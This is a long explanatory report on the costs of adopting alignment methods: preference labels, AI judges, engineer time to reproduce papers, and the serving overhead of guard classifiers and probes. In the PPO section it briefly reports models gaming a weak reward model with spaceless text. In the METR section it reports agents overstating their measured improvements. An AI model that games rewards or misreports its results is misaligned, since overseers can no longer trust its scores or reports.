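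An adopter may also need fewer training runs than a researcher. A researcher wants to know whether a method is better on average, which depends on what other seeds would have produced, but an adopter that has already trained a model only needs to know whether that model is better than the one it uses now. It can find out by using more test questions and sampling repeated answers, which is much cheaper than retraining. If it trains several seeds and keeps the best, as the *Tülu 3* team did for supervised fine-tuning, it should test the chosen model again on new questions, because luck probably raised its first score a little.

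## What do human labels cost, and why is the sum missing?

Human labels can be one of an adopter's largest costs, yet many papers on alignment methods give no figure for them because the researchers paid nothing, having reused public data. "Direct Preference Optimization", for example, uses Anthropic's conversations and OpenAI's comparisons of summaries. An adopter usually has to buy labels that fit its own product and rules.

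### How reuse hides the cost

Guo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization*, write that most preference methods assume large human-labelled datasets are available, "overlooking the substantial data acquisition costs involved". Their own experiments use four public datasets. This is sensible, since shared data make methods easier to compare, but it doesn't show the reader what the labels cost.

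Reusing datasets can even obscure who labelled them. *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning* (2025) describes a training mixture of eight public datasets with about 796,000 examples. Some of the labels come from people, some from Reddit users' activity, and others, including UltraFeedback's, from GPT-4. But Guo and colleagues call UltraFeedback's labels human.

Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026), in *Human or Synthetic?*, estimated what an organisation would pay to commission such labels. They started from an earlier project in which crowdworkers tried to provoke a model into harmful answers. That project cost at least $60,000 for roughly 39,000 to 45,000 examples, or about $1.30 to $1.55 each, and they used the lower figure. At $1.30, the 170,000 conversations that Rafailov and colleagues used to test DPO would cost $221,000. This is a rough guide, because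 the price comes from a different task and covers only the crowdworkers' pay. Banerjee and colleagues didn't buy any of the human training labels in their own study either, but took them all from public datasets.

An adopter can use the same free data, but the data may not suit the adopter's purpose. Banerjee and colleagues trained three models on SHP, a public dataset that treats the higher-scoring of two Reddit comments as the better answer, and all three became less helpful. HelpSteer3, whose annotators compared assistants' answers under explicit guidelines, gave better results than Anthropic's dataset, even though the test questions came from Anthropic's.

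Sorting good public data from bad also costs money. For *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) collected 40 million public preference pairs to train reward models. In an early test, adding 12 million unchecked pairs to a small starting set made almost no difference. A model with 8 billion parameters, trained on 290,000 checked and corrected pairs, beat the best earlier open reward model, which had 70 billion. The human part of the checking took fewer than 20 annotators about nine months.

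### The parts of the bill

The wage for one judgement is only part of what a label costs. For a preference pair that an adopter can actually use,

$$\text{cost per usable pair} = \frac{r \times t \times w \times (1+m)}{a} + \frac{G}{n}$$

Here r is the number of people who rate each pair, t is the paid time per rating in hours, and w is the hourly wage. The margin m is what the vendor or platform adds to wages, and a is the share of pairs that pass quality checks. G is the fixed cost of recruiting and training raters, running a pilot, and writing and revising the guidelines. Dividing G by n, the number of usable pairs, gives the fixed cost per usable pair. If G includes staff time spent on guidelines, the adopter should leave that time out of S, the separate entry for staff.

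Every input in the following example is an assumption.

| Input | Assumed value |
|---|---|
| Raters per pair (r) | 3 |
| Paid time per rating (t) | 2 minutes |
| Wage (w) | $15 an hour |
| Margin (m) | One third |
| Share of pairs kept (a) | 80% |
| Fixed cost (G) | $10,000 |
| Usable pairs (n) | 10,000 |

One rating costs $0.50 in wages, so three cost $1.50. The margin raises this to $2.00, and rejected pairs raise it to $2.50. The fixed cost adds $1.00, which brings the total to $3.50 per pair, seven times the wage for a single rating. The full dataset of 10,000 pairs therefore costs $35,000. An adopter that needed only 1,000 pairs would pay $12.50 for each, because the fixed cost would hardly shrink. With experts at $50 an hour, the original 10,000 pairs would cost about $93,000.

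Published bills show that these extras can be large. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) itemises the cost of labelling 5,000 TikTok comments for hate speech through Prolific, a platform for recruiting study participants. The main round of labelling cost £162, an initial test and a pilot together cost £72, and the platform's fee was about £78. The main round was 52% of the bill, and the fee added a third to wages. The total came to $416, or about 8 cents per comment. At £9 an hour, the wages bought about 19 seconds of work per comment, much less time than it takes to compare two long answers.

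The number of raters varies too. According to *ResponseRank* (2025), the public dataset MultiPref has nearly 42,000 ratings, four for each of its 10,461 pairs. Two of the four come from crowdworkers and two from people with a graduate degree in the subject. *ResponseRank* trains on one randomly chosen rating per pair, to imitate typical practice. An adopter might reasonably pay for one rating per pair in its training data and for several only in its test set, where each wrong label does more harm.

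Specialists cost several times as much as crowdworkers. *MedFabric* (2026) reports paying three annotators with biomedical training $50 an hour, about four times the £9 rate. Each also joined a call about the task before starting, and the hourly rate doesn't cover the research team's time on those calls.

Discarded work can also raise the price of labels. In *Who Annotates in NLP?*, Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) asked 12 academics to record how papers described their human annotators. The team started with 61 papers but dropped 20, mostly because the academics couldn't agree on how many labelling tasks a paper contained or because it contained too many. The team estimates that the staff time cost €6,300, or about €103 for each paper they started with and €154 for each one they could use.

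Adopters that need a lot of data often buy it from a vendor, as Lambert describes doing at Hugging Face. Buyer and vendor first agree on detailed instructions, including priorities and awkward cases. Buyers have to book work on popular subjects such as mathematics weeks ahead. The data arrive in weekly batches. Hugging Face's delivery took six weeks, and the first weeks were for calibration. The team hoped the later batches would improve its model, but its training process wasn't ready, so it had to keep collecting ratings of answers from models it had little confidence in.

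Lambert thinks buyers have probably "wasted" millions of dollars on data that never reached a final model. Lambert also writes that vendors' standard contracts often forbid buyers from publishing what they make with the data. This may be one reason researchers keep reusing the same few public datasets.

### Prices per pair and spending against compute

Liu and colleagues give one of the few first-hand prices for preference labels, $0.10 to $0.70 per pair. Each pair took between 10 seconds and 5 minutes to label. The team produced 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week, so nine months of work would produce roughly 80,000 to 120,000 labels and cost roughly $8,000 to $82,000. Some co-authors also labelled pairs without pay to speed things up, and an adopter would have to pay someone for that work.

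Labels can cost far more than the training run that uses them. In *Balancing the Budget* (2025), Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter fine-tuned a model with 8 billion parameters on 10,000 examples in about an hour, on a processor that rents for $1.75 an hour. They cite an estimate of $0.50 to $1.00 per human label, which would make the labels for that run cost $5,000 to $10,000. (They put the training cost at $0.00001 per example, but their own figures give about $0.0002.)

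Including tuning narrows the gap between labeling and compute costs, but it remains wide. The search over 18 DPO settings on a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, described earlier, took about 2,500 GPU-hours including evaluation, or $5,000 at $2 an hour. It used 259,000 preference pairs, which would cost about $337,000 for humans to label at $1.30 each. Few adopters would buy that many labels, but at $3.50 per pair, even 1,430 would cost as much as the search.

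Label and compute costs are harder to compare at the largest AI companies. Lambert puts RLHF data budgets after ChatGPT's release at $100,000 to $1 million, more than open research groups could afford. Zhu and Kang, in *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs*, argue that data now probably costs more. They cite a Bloomberg report that Scale AI, a data-labelling company, had revenue of about $870 million in 2024 and expected $2 billion in 2025.

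Whether that is a lot depends on which compute figure you compare it with. Epoch AI's central estimate for OpenAI's final runs in 2024 was about $500 million, but its estimate for all of OpenAI's R&D compute that year was $5 billion. Scale AI also had more than one customer, so its revenue doesn't show what any one company spent. *Feeding the machine*, a feature article on the data industry, reports guesses from investors and insiders that all buyers together spent more than $10 billion in a single year, but adds that there are "no good statistics".

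An adopter can sometimes buy fewer labels by choosing prompts carefully. Guo and colleagues had a model write several answers to each prompt and used an existing reward model to predict which answer in each pair people would prefer. They expected little benefit from training on a prompt if the predictions were close to even for every pair. Training on the 10% of prompts whose predictions varied most gave better results than training on the whole dataset. However, the labels in that test came from GPT-4, and an adopter with unusual requirements may not have a suitable reward model.

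### What papers say about annotators and their pay

Audits of machine learning papers have found large gaps in what they report about labelling. In *Annotation Practices in Societally Impactful Machine Learning Applications*, a bachelor's thesis at Delft University of Technology, Lupşa (2025) examined datasets behind highly cited NeurIPS papers, taking the 20 most influential from each of three overlapping periods. Of the datasets to which each question applied, 48% lacked details of annotator training, 41% lacked details of screening, and 43% didn't report how far annotators agreed with one another. Training, screening and repeated ratings all cost money, so without these details an adopter building a similar dataset can't tell which of them to budget for.

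Older papers reported pay even less often. *Garbage In, Garbage Out?* (2019) audited studies that applied machine learning to social media data, and none of those using crowdworkers mentioned compensation. A broader follow-up, *"Garbage In, Garbage Out" Revisited* (2021), found no information on compensation in 31 of 45 papers with new human labels. Of the 703 NLP conference papers from 2015 to 2020 that *Beyond Fair Pay* (2021) identified as using crowdworkers, 17% discussed payment.

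The largest audit suggests that reporting has improved. Kunilovskaya and colleagues used a language model to extract details of 2,667 labelling tasks from 1,603 NLP papers. Information about pay was missing for 62.5% of tasks in 2018–2021 and 36.7% in 2022–2025. The share with a specific pay rate reported rose from 18.1% to 31.8%. The team chose papers whose titles or abstracts mentioned human annotation, and such papers may report more about it than most. Reporting was poorer for tasks where people evaluated a model's output than for tasks where they built a dataset. Papers on alignment methods often use people as evaluators, to judge whether the new model's answers are better.

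Conference rules mostly concern the rate of pay rather than the total cost. NeurIPS requires authors who hire crowdworkers or contractors to pay at least the minimum hourly wage where the work takes place, and its checklist asks for details of compensation. In its checklist answer, *When Empathy Misses the Goal* (2026) reports that two raters recruited through Prolific earned £9 an hour. That addresses whether the pay was fair, but readers can't work out the cost without the hours and the platform's fee. ACL Rolling Review comes closer by asking for the amount paid per task and how the authors decided it was fair, but it doesn't ask for the total.

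By contrast, *Beyond Fair Pay* notes that many older papers gave the cost per task or for the whole dataset but not the hourly wage. This makes it easier to budget from these papers but harder to judge whether the workers earned enough.

Authors can also follow the rules in full and have no label cost to report. On the NeurIPS checklist, "not applicable" is the right answer for a paper that involved no crowdsourcing or research with human subjects, which covers most papers that only reuse public labels. In other cases the labellers are already on the payroll. *PRISM* (2026) says that members of a related research lab did its labelling during their normal paid hours, so there was no rate per item and the expense is part of the lab's salaries.

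### Replacing raters with AI judges

An AI judge is a language model that picks the better of two answers in place of a human rater. It is usually far cheaper, but how much cheaper depends on the model. *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026) compares ways of labelling the opinions in short texts. Paying three crowdworkers to label one text cost £0.41 in total, including fees. Labelling it with an openly available model on the team's own hardware would cost at most a quarter of a cent, and with GPT-5.2 Pro, one of OpenAI's most expensive models, about 36 cents.

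| Source | Human price per item | AI price per item |
|---|---|---|
| Banerjee and colleagues, helpfulness pairs | $1.30 (estimate) | $0.010 |
| Banerjee and colleagues, summary pairs | $1.30 (estimate) | $0.019 |
| *Balancing the Budget* | $0.50–1.00 (estimate) | $0.001–0.01 |
| *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* | $0.083 | $0.001 |
| *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis*, own hardware | £0.41 for three raters | At most $0.0025 |
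| The same paper, GPT-5.2 Pro | £0.41 for three raters | $0.36 |

The cost also depends on how many times the judge votes. For their helpfulness data, Banerjee and colleagues spent about $16 on generating conversations and $1,053 on judging them, because the judge voted 32 times on each of about 106,000 pairs. A single vote would have agreed with the majority 92% of the time on average and cut the total from $1,068 to less than $50. Other teams pay for several judges. *TaP* (2025) describes judging every pair with at least five models, and using GPT-4 only on pairs from its own prompts because of its price.

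These bills are easy to publish because the provider has already added them up. *Writing-RL* (2025) reports that building its dataset took about 76 GPU-hours and $608.71 in fees to AI companies, $375.52 of it for one Claude model. It notes that later users won't have to pay this again, which is true as long as they want the same data.

Banerjee and colleagues compared human and synthetic data at equal budgets. For $1,000, an adopter could get 769 human-labelled pairs or roughly 98,000 synthetic ones. The synthetic data gave most of its benefit within the first few hundred dollars, and did at least as well as human data at every budget where the team tried both. On helpfulness, $13,000 of human labels beat the best synthetic result for two of the three models. On summaries, human labels never matched the synthetic data. A small set of human labels could even make a model worse. One model's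 win rate on summaries fell from 41% to 20% after training on 230 human-labelled pairs, and it took about 6,000 pairs, or $7,800, to rise above 41% again.

This is good evidence for trying synthetic data first, but the comparison may favour the synthetic data. Another AI model scored the results, and it may prefer the same kinds of responses as the model that labelled the synthetic pairs. The team also used the same learning rate for every dataset. With 769 pairs, supervised fine-tuning and DPO each made fewer than 100 updates to the model, and a higher learning rate might have worked better with so few updates.

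People can still improve on AI labels. Liu and colleagues had different combinations of people and models relabel pairs that their annotators had already checked. On questions with a fairly clear answer, AI judges alone matched the checked labels 75% of the time, people without AI tools 81%, and AI judges guided by similar human-labelled examples 93%. On more subjective questions, the respective figures were 63%, 76% and 84%. The annotators had used AI tools to make the checked labels, which probably favours the combined approach somewhat.

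Studies that use AI models to label or score data also need people to check the results. In the hate-speech study, GPT-5.2 labelled nearly 26,000 comments for $28, but the team also needed 1,200 human labels to test the resulting classifiers. At 8.3 cents each, those cost about $100, more than three times the AI bill. Banerjee and colleagues checked the model that scored their results against the judgments of two of the authors, on 50 comparisons per task. On helpfulness, the model agreed with them 72% and 76% of the time, and they agreed with each other 80% of the time. With only 50 comparisons, each figure has a margin of error of about 12 points.

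Suppose the adopter in the earlier example used an AI judge at one cent per pair. Labelling 10,000 pairs would cost $100 instead of $25,000. To measure the judge's agreement with people to within 3 percentage points, the adopter would need human labels on about 780 pairs, which would cost $1,950 at $2.50 each. Most of the $10,000 fixed cost would probably remain, because the judge needs written guidelines and the people checking it need training. The total would be about $12,000 instead of $35,000. The adopter would save only about two thirds of the bill, even though AI labels are more than 99% cheaper than human ones.

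## How much staff time does it take to make a published method work?

Few teams record how many hours their engineers spend on one method, though labeling costs appear on invoices and compute use is logged. Engineers first read the paper, often several times, and work out the details it omits. They then write or adapt the code and debug it until the score is close to the published one. Teams adopting the method must also fit it to their own model and codebase, build tests for their product, and keep everything running as the underlying software changes.

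It is hard to tell from finished code how many hours went into it. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do, interviewed two engineers in 2026 about their improvements to the training code of a small language model. One reported spending 40 hours on reading and experiments for a small patch, while an AI model that saw the patch, the discussion around it and the timing logs estimated about 7 hours. Both engineers said they had spent most of their time on ideas that failed. One of them had spent about 70 hours on a first contribution, mostly learning the codebase and the submission process, and about 10 minutes on the latest.

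Better evidence comes from people who tried to reproduce published work and recorded how long they spent. Nearly all of this evidence concerns machine learning in general rather than alignment in particular.

### Reproduction attempts and how long they took

Few papers get an independent check, so an adopter may well be the first outsider to try a method. *Position: Let's Strengthen Verifiability If We Can't Enforce Reproducibility* (2026) reports that the reproducibility challenge at NeurIPS 2019 covered 173 of the 1,427 accepted papers.

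For *A Step Toward Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning Research*, Raff (2019) tried to reimplement 255 papers from 1984 to 2017 without looking at the authors' code. Raff counted a paper as reproduced if the new code confirmed at least 75% of its claims, and succeeded with 162, or 63.5%. The failures, as Raff remembered them, came from ambiguous notation, missing steps and unreported hyperparameters. Raff also emailed questions about 50 of the papers to their authors, and reproduced 22 of the 26 papers whose authors replied but only 1 of the 24 whose authors didn't. Authors who answer emails may also write clearer papers, which could explain some of the difference, but an adopter stuck on a detail loses little by asking.

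Raff later used dates from a reference manager and a code repository to work out how long 90 of the successful reproductions had taken. *Research Reproducibility as a Survival Analysis* (Raff, 2020) reports a median of 53.5 days and a mean of 218.8, which is higher because some papers took years. These are calendar days, and Raff worked on the papers on and off, so the figures can't be converted into wages. They also exclude the time spent on the 93 failures.

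*REFORMS* (Kapoor, Cantrell and colleagues, 2023), a set of reporting standards for science that uses machine learning, says that two editors of a special issue of a sociology journal spent 13 months trying to verify the code behind it, and succeeded for 7 of 12 papers. The 13-month figure needs the same caution. The numbers match the editors' own account, *Successes and struggles with computational reproducibility* (Liu and Salganik), but there the 13 months is the time between submission and publication, when the editors were also handling other manuscripts and the normal peer review.

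Liu and Salganik had the authors' code from the start, but at first they could reproduce only 2 of 14 submissions. One paper of average difficulty came as a single file of code that needed 13 software packages, and they exchanged 28 emails with the paper's author. Setting up the software took an hour of computing time and running the code often took several more, so each attempted fix meant a long wait.

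The more packages a method needs, the more likely it is that one will fail to install. If each of n packages installs correctly with probability p, the chance that at least one fails is 1 − pⁿ. With p at 99%, that is 12% for 13 packages and 58% for 87, the number another submission needed. The same risk returns whenever someone has to move the code to a new machine, and by then its authors may remember little about it. Liu and Salganik noticed that some authors took longer to answer as the months passed because they hadn't touched their code in so long. An adopter that maintains a method for years will have the same difficulty with its own former employees.

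In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Open Science in AI*, Gundersen, Cappelen and colleagues (2024) recorded the hours they spent trying to reproduce published AI research. They chose 30 highly cited papers from 2012, 2014 and 2016, and set aside eight that needed data or hardware they couldn't get. They spent at most 40 hours of focused work on each of the other 22. They finished every experiment for only three papers and ran out of time on 12. The recorded times average about 32 hours, but the limit makes this a poor estimate of how long a full reproduction takes. The team also recorded 40 hours whenever it gave up early for lack of computing power.

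Access to the original code helped a lot. Gundersen and colleagues at least partly reproduced 6 of the 7 papers with public code and data, and 5 of the 15 with public data only. A paper needed only one matching experiment to count, and for one of the successful papers the team completed one experiment out of ten. Messy or incomplete code didn't seem to matter much, but problems with data did. The team reproduced none of the five papers whose online dataset differed from the one described in the paper.

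For *PaperBench* (2025), Starace, Jaffe and colleagues at OpenAI tested more recent work by recruiting eight people who had a doctorate in machine learning or were studying for one. Three people tried to reproduce each of four papers from a 2024 conference, and the best of the three continued after the first week. They had to write all the code themselves but could use AI assistants. On three of the papers, the best attempts averaged 41.4% after 48 hours, where 100% means meeting every item on a detailed list of requirements. The 48 hours include time when experiments ran unattended, so the hands-on work was shorter. Participants also had written clarifications from the papers' authors, which an adopter usually won't have.

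These studies probably overstate the work in one respect, because an adopter rarely needs to reproduce every experiment in a paper. But they mostly involved small models, and none of the researchers had to put a method into a product. Raff had access to a computing cluster and still never reproduced a paper that needed one. This suggests that adapting a method to a 70-billion-parameter model may be difficult, although the software for large training runs has improved since 2017.

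### Twenty-five details behind one RLHF experiment

Alignment has at least one well-documented case. In *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024) reproduced a 2020 OpenAI experiment that trained models to summarise Reddit posts. They chose it partly because short summaries are easy to check. Their paper lists 25 details of the data, models and training.

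OpenAI had released code and a trained model, but the team still had to guess at some details. For instance, OpenAI reported training on a million examples, but the training set contained only 116,722 posts, so the team inferred that OpenAI had reshuffled and reused them. The OpenAI paper and its code also give different scales for the random starting weights in part of the reward model, and an engineer working from the paper alone would have had no reason to suspect an error. The paper sets the scale at 1/(d + 1), where d is the width of the model, while the code uses the square root of that, which is about 45 times as large at a width of 2,048.

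Engineers discover other details only when something goes wrong. For example, a trained model may write a good summary and then keep writing, which can be caused by a common shortcut in preparing the data. The texts in a batch have to be the same length, so engineers fill out the shorter ones with a padding marker and set the training code to ignore it. Many use the end-of-text marker as padding. The training code then ignores the real end markers too, so the model never learns to stop.

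The fault doesn't show up in the training loss, because the loss excludes the ignored positions. Someone has to notice the overlong outputs, then go through a training example piece by piece to see which parts the code counts towards the loss. The fix is to use a separate padding marker. If nobody finds the fault, it also affects the next stage, because the reward model scores each answer at its end marker, and an answer without one has no valid score.

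A second failure involves dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training. PPO compares the probability that the model now gives each token (a word or part of a word) with the probability it gave when it wrote the answer:

$$r = \frac{\pi_{\text{now}}(\text{token})}{\pi_{\text{when written}}(\text{token})}$$

On the first pass over a batch, the model hasn't changed yet, so r should be 1. With dropout on, the same model gives slightly different probabilities each time, so r moves away from 1 before any learning has happened. The penalty for drifting from the starting model also becomes unreliable.

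Huang and colleagues therefore turn dropout off. An engineer who didn't know about this could easily blame the unstable training on a bad learning rate and spend days on tuning. Logging r on the first pass would expose the fault within minutes, but only to someone who knows what the value should be. The seed fault that made Li's repeated runs identical also came from one default setting and produced no error message.

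The third case came from the reward model rather than a bug in the code. Two of the team's runs with 1-billion-parameter models reached a higher reward than the others, so by PPO's own measure they had gone well. But when GPT-3.5 compared their summaries with human-written ones, it preferred the models' summaries less than 20% of the time. The team read some of the outputs and found whole sentences with the spaces removed. PPO had trained the models to write strange text that the reward model happened to score highly. The reward model was also weak, agreeing with GPT-3.5 on only about 40% of comparisons, which is worse than chance. Finding the problem required a second judge and a person to read the summaries, because checking the PPO code line by line would have turned up nothing wrong.

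Adopters who use a well-maintained library should inherit many of the fixes from this work, but they benefit less when their setting differs from the published one. Verma's book *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training: What Broke & Why* (2026) describes many such cases. They involve reinforcement learning on one or a few GPUs, with a program checking the answers instead of a reward model trained on preferences.

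In one project, Verma was training a model to use a search engine when its entropy, the variety in its outputs, collapsed at step 30. Verma had eight papers open, but they reported results from models ten times the size and left out the failures. The fix took five versions. In the second and third, entropy shot up instead. The fourth used a published remedy called Clip-Higher, which wasn't enough by itself, and the fifth used Clip-Cov, from a different paper. An engineer with both papers would still have had to work out which remedy applied.

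Verma's tests could also mislead. In one run, the reward rose for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell. In another case, a test with 36 examples ranked the systems differently from one with 500. Sampling error could explain this, because at an accuracy of 50% the margin of error is about 16 points with 36 examples and 4 points with 500. An adopter whose test is too small may spend weeks investigating differences that don't exist.

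### What coding agents have changed

Agents have greatly reduced the work of writing code, but there is less evidence that they have reduced the work of deciding whether a result is right. When Starace and colleagues scored only the code, OpenAI's o1, a model from December 2024, got 43.4%. In other attempts, where the code also had to run and match the results of the paper being replicated, it got 24.4%. It was ahead of the human participants early on but made little progress after the first hour, and they overtook it after about a day.

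Those scores are two years out of date, but the effort that grading took is still informative. An expert needed tens of hours to grade one attempt, comparable to the 48 hours the participants spent making it. An AI judge did the grading for about $66 and was reasonably accurate, with an F1 score of 0.83. But someone first had to write the list of requirements, which took several weeks per paper with help from one of its authors.

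More recent estimates of the time saved rely on people's own impressions. METR cites productivity gains of roughly fourfold, reported by Anthropic for its Mythos Preview model, and twofold, from METR's own research. Both sources advise caution. Anthropic also reported that its staff merged eight times as much code with the model. If both of Anthropic's figures are about right, productivity grew by half the factor that code volume did, as one would expect if writing code became much faster but the rest of the job didn't.

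In July 2026, METR published a comparison that combined the costs of labour, model fees and computing in one price. The task came from a public contest to reduce the time needed to train a small language model to a fixed standard. METR estimated from its interviews that people needed about 16 hours for each 1% improvement, or $2,400 at $150 an hour, which it rounded to $2,500. It then let agents spend up to $10,000 per run. GPU time made up 70% to 90% of the cost of most runs.

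An agent's "expenditure horizon" is METR's term for the budget at which the agent and people would achieve the same improvement. The agent is better value on smaller budgets, and people are better value on larger ones. The horizon was zero for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, $2,300 for GPT-5.5 and $3,300 for Claude Opus 4.8. These figures depend heavily on the assumed cost of human work. If people could achieve a 1% improvement for $1,000, the horizon would fall to $160 for GPT-5.5 and $120 for Claude Opus 4.8. If the same improvement cost $10,000, the horizons would rise to $9,400 and $14,400.

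The agents' own measurements overstated their progress. METR reran each claimed improvement at least 40 times, and the gains from GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 disappeared. The contest's maintainer then reviewed the ideas from the two best models and judged about 70% worth accepting. Those acceptable ideas accounted for about 60% of the speed-up from Opus 4.8 and 50% of that from GPT-5.5. Some of the rejected changes were tuned so closely to the contest's target that they would probably have failed elsewhere.

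It is unclear whether agents would do better or worse at adopting an alignment method than they did in the contest. Adapting a documented method is probably easier for an agent than improving on the contest's record, since two years of human effort had already made further gains hard to find. But the contest has a single score that takes under two minutes of training to measure, whereas an adopter has to judge whether its model has become more helpful or safer. METR tested agents working alone, while most adopters would pair them with an engineer. Later models have probably also improved on these results.

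Suppose a project takes 160 hours, half for writing code and half for diagnosing faults and checking results. An agent that made the coding four times faster would bring the total down to 100 hours, because the other 80 hours would be unchanged. Agents also help with diagnosis. GPT-5.5, for instance, found a way to load data faster by analysing timings in its own training logs, and the maintainer liked that change best. An adopter in late 2026 can reasonably budget much less time for coding than these older reproduction studies suggest, but cutting the time for checking by as much would be risky.

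### Person-months in money

The simplest conversion is

$$\text{staff cost} = \text{person-months} \times \frac{\text{annual salary}}{12} \times (1 + h)$$

where h covers the employer's extra costs, such as payroll taxes and equipment. METR's $150 an hour corresponds to about $300,000 a year, which it considers a reasonable starting salary for a junior AI researcher. With h at zero, a person-month of 167 hours costs $25,000. If h is 30%, it costs $32,500. Many adopters pay much less, and at $100,000 a year a month would cost about $8,300 before extras.

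The table compares the cost of staff time, at $150 an hour, with the cost of the *Tülu 3* team's DPO run on its 8-billion-parameter model. That run took 80 GPU-hours, or $160 at $2 per GPU-hour.

| Staff time | Hours | Cost | Number of 8B DPO runs for the same money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit per paper, Gundersen and colleagues | 40 | $6,000 | 38 |
| Best attempts, Starace and colleagues (includes unattended runs) | 48 | $7,200 | 45 |
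| First contribution by one of METR's interviewees | 70 | $10,500 | 66 |
| One person-month | 167 | $25,000 | 156 |
| Three person-months | 500 | $75,000 | 469 |

The final run costs about as much as 64 minutes of an engineer's time. Even the same team's DPO run on a 70-billion-parameter model costs only about $2,400, or 16 hours of an engineer's pay. For a method like DPO, staff time will usually cost far more than the final run, even if engineers earn a third of METR's wage.

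Large-scale reinforcement learning can cost far more in compute than a person-month of staff time. The cost of a person-month would buy 12,500 GPU-hours, which is more than six times what all the final DPO runs for Olmo 3 used, but only about a ninth of what its final reinforcement learning runs used.

The search over 18 DPO settings on a 4-billion-parameter model cost about $5,000 including evaluation, or 33 hours of an engineer's pay. Paying an engineer for a full week to work out which settings to skip would cost an adopter more than running all 18.

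## What does a method add to the price of every request?

Even after a method is set up, it may raise the cost of serving each request. For DPO and RLHF, this extra cost, c in the formula for total cost, is close to zero because the trained model is the same size as the one it replaces, though it will rise if training makes the answers longer. Checking inputs and outputs always adds some cost. Published overheads for methods applied while the model is in use range from under 1% to about 1,300%, partly because the methods differ and partly because the papers measure different things.

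### Where the extra work comes from

A method usually adds to the price of a request by running a second model on the request, the answer or both. The added cost depends mainly on the second model's size relative to the main model. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) notes that a monitor as capable as the main model could double the cost of serving.

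A guard can keep its cost down by writing very little. Language models process existing text in parallel but write new text one token at a time, so a token of output takes longer than a token of input. The guard in *Persona Guardrail* (2026) writes a single token to allow or block the request and spends nearly all its time processing the prompt.

Other guards generate more text. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, for example, reasons through a written policy before it gives a verdict. TechInformed, a trade publication, reports that OpenAI has devoted up to 16% of total compute to safety reasoning in some launches. If that total includes the main model, the reasoning adds about 19% to the compute used for everything else. The guard in *Protect* (2025) also writes an explanation, but it gives its label first, so the system can act on the label without waiting for the explanation.

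Running the model several times per answer takes even more compute. Best-of-N sampling, described earlier, multiplies the amount of text generated by N. SmoothLLM, a defence against misuse, runs several altered copies of each prompt and combines the results. *DoubtProbe* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that SmoothLLM took about 14 times as long as the unguarded model.

A probe needs far less computation than a separate classifier because it reuses the main model's internal activity. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) gives an example with 46 layers and 4,096 numbers per layer. The probe does one multiplication and one addition per number, so it needs 2 × 46 × 4,096, or about 377,000, operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters would need about 8 billion, roughly 21,000 times as many.

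### Compute, delay and capacity

Papers use "overhead" for at least three quantities: compute (the extra processor work per request), delay (the extra time a user waits), and lost capacity (the drop in the number of requests the same processors can serve in an hour at an acceptable speed).

A method can add no delay to a request and still reduce the number of requests a system can handle at once. *HE-Guardrail* (2026) describes guards for a system that runs language models on encrypted text. None of the guards added delay, because the main model took longer to write its 200-token answer than the guards took to reach a verdict. The guards still used computation and memory on a second processor. In one arrangement, Meta's safety classifier Llama Guard shared the main model's slots, which cut the number of requests the system could handle at once from sixteen to eight.

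Capacity is the most useful quantity for a budget because it converts directly into money. If the processors cost P per hour, and serve R₀ requests an hour without the check and R₁ with it, then

$$c = P\left(\frac{1}{R_1} - \frac{1}{R_0}\right)$$

In an invented example, a processor costs $2 an hour and serves 2,000 requests an hour without the check and 1,900 with it. The check raises the cost per request from 0.100 to 0.105 cents, or by 5.3%.

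The formula assumes that the processors are busy. Servers handle requests in batches, and *SLIM* (2026) shows that as batches grow, total output at first rises almost in proportion to the number of requests, then levels off while each request takes longer. A guard may therefore use only spare capacity on a half-idle server, but on a full one it displaces other requests or forces the adopter to rent more processors.

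### Constitutional Classifiers, from 23.7% to about 1%

Anthropic has published more than most companies about what a safeguard costs to run. Its Constitutional Classifiers block requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They are named after the constitution, a set of written rules that a language model uses to generate their training examples.

In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) used one classifier to check the request and another to score the answer token by token as the main model wrote it. The user can start reading before the answer is complete, and the system can stop the answer partway through. This limits the delay, but both classifiers still have to process the text.

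The team built the classifiers from Claude 3.5 Haiku to guard a larger model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and estimated the overhead at 23.7%. They applied estimated costs per input and output token to a random sample of real queries, and assumed an efficient implementation that stores and reuses work on repeated prompts. An earlier prototype used classifiers built from the same model they guarded. Anthropic's public announcement, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), describes the prototype as expensive to run but doesn't give a figure.

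Sharma and colleagues presented a 23.7% overhead as compatible with practical deployment. A year later, Cunningham and colleagues, also at Anthropic, wrote that the overhead and the refusal rate had "limited the deployment viability" of that system. They first strengthened it by replacing its pair of classifiers with a single one that processed each answer together with the request and used about 50% more compute. They then reduced the compute in two steps.

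| System | Relative compute | Estimated overhead | Refusals on real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last generation: separate classifiers for request and answer | 100 | 23.7% | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150 | 36% | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, passing about 10% to a larger one | 27.8 | 6.6% | 0.036% |
| Probe, passing about 5.5% to the larger classifier | 3.5 | 0.8% | 0.050% |

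The overhead column is an estimate, 23.7% multiplied by the relative compute. Cunningham and colleagues label their column "Relative Compute Overhead (%)", so a reader could mistake 3.5 for the overhead.

The estimate's starting point is weak because the system called the "last generation" in 2026 isn't quite the one whose overhead Sharma and colleagues reported. The "last generation" system had a smaller answer classifier and guarded a different model, Claude Sonnet 3.7. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, which announced the new system, gives a separate figure of roughly 1% "if applied to Claude Opus 4.0 traffic".

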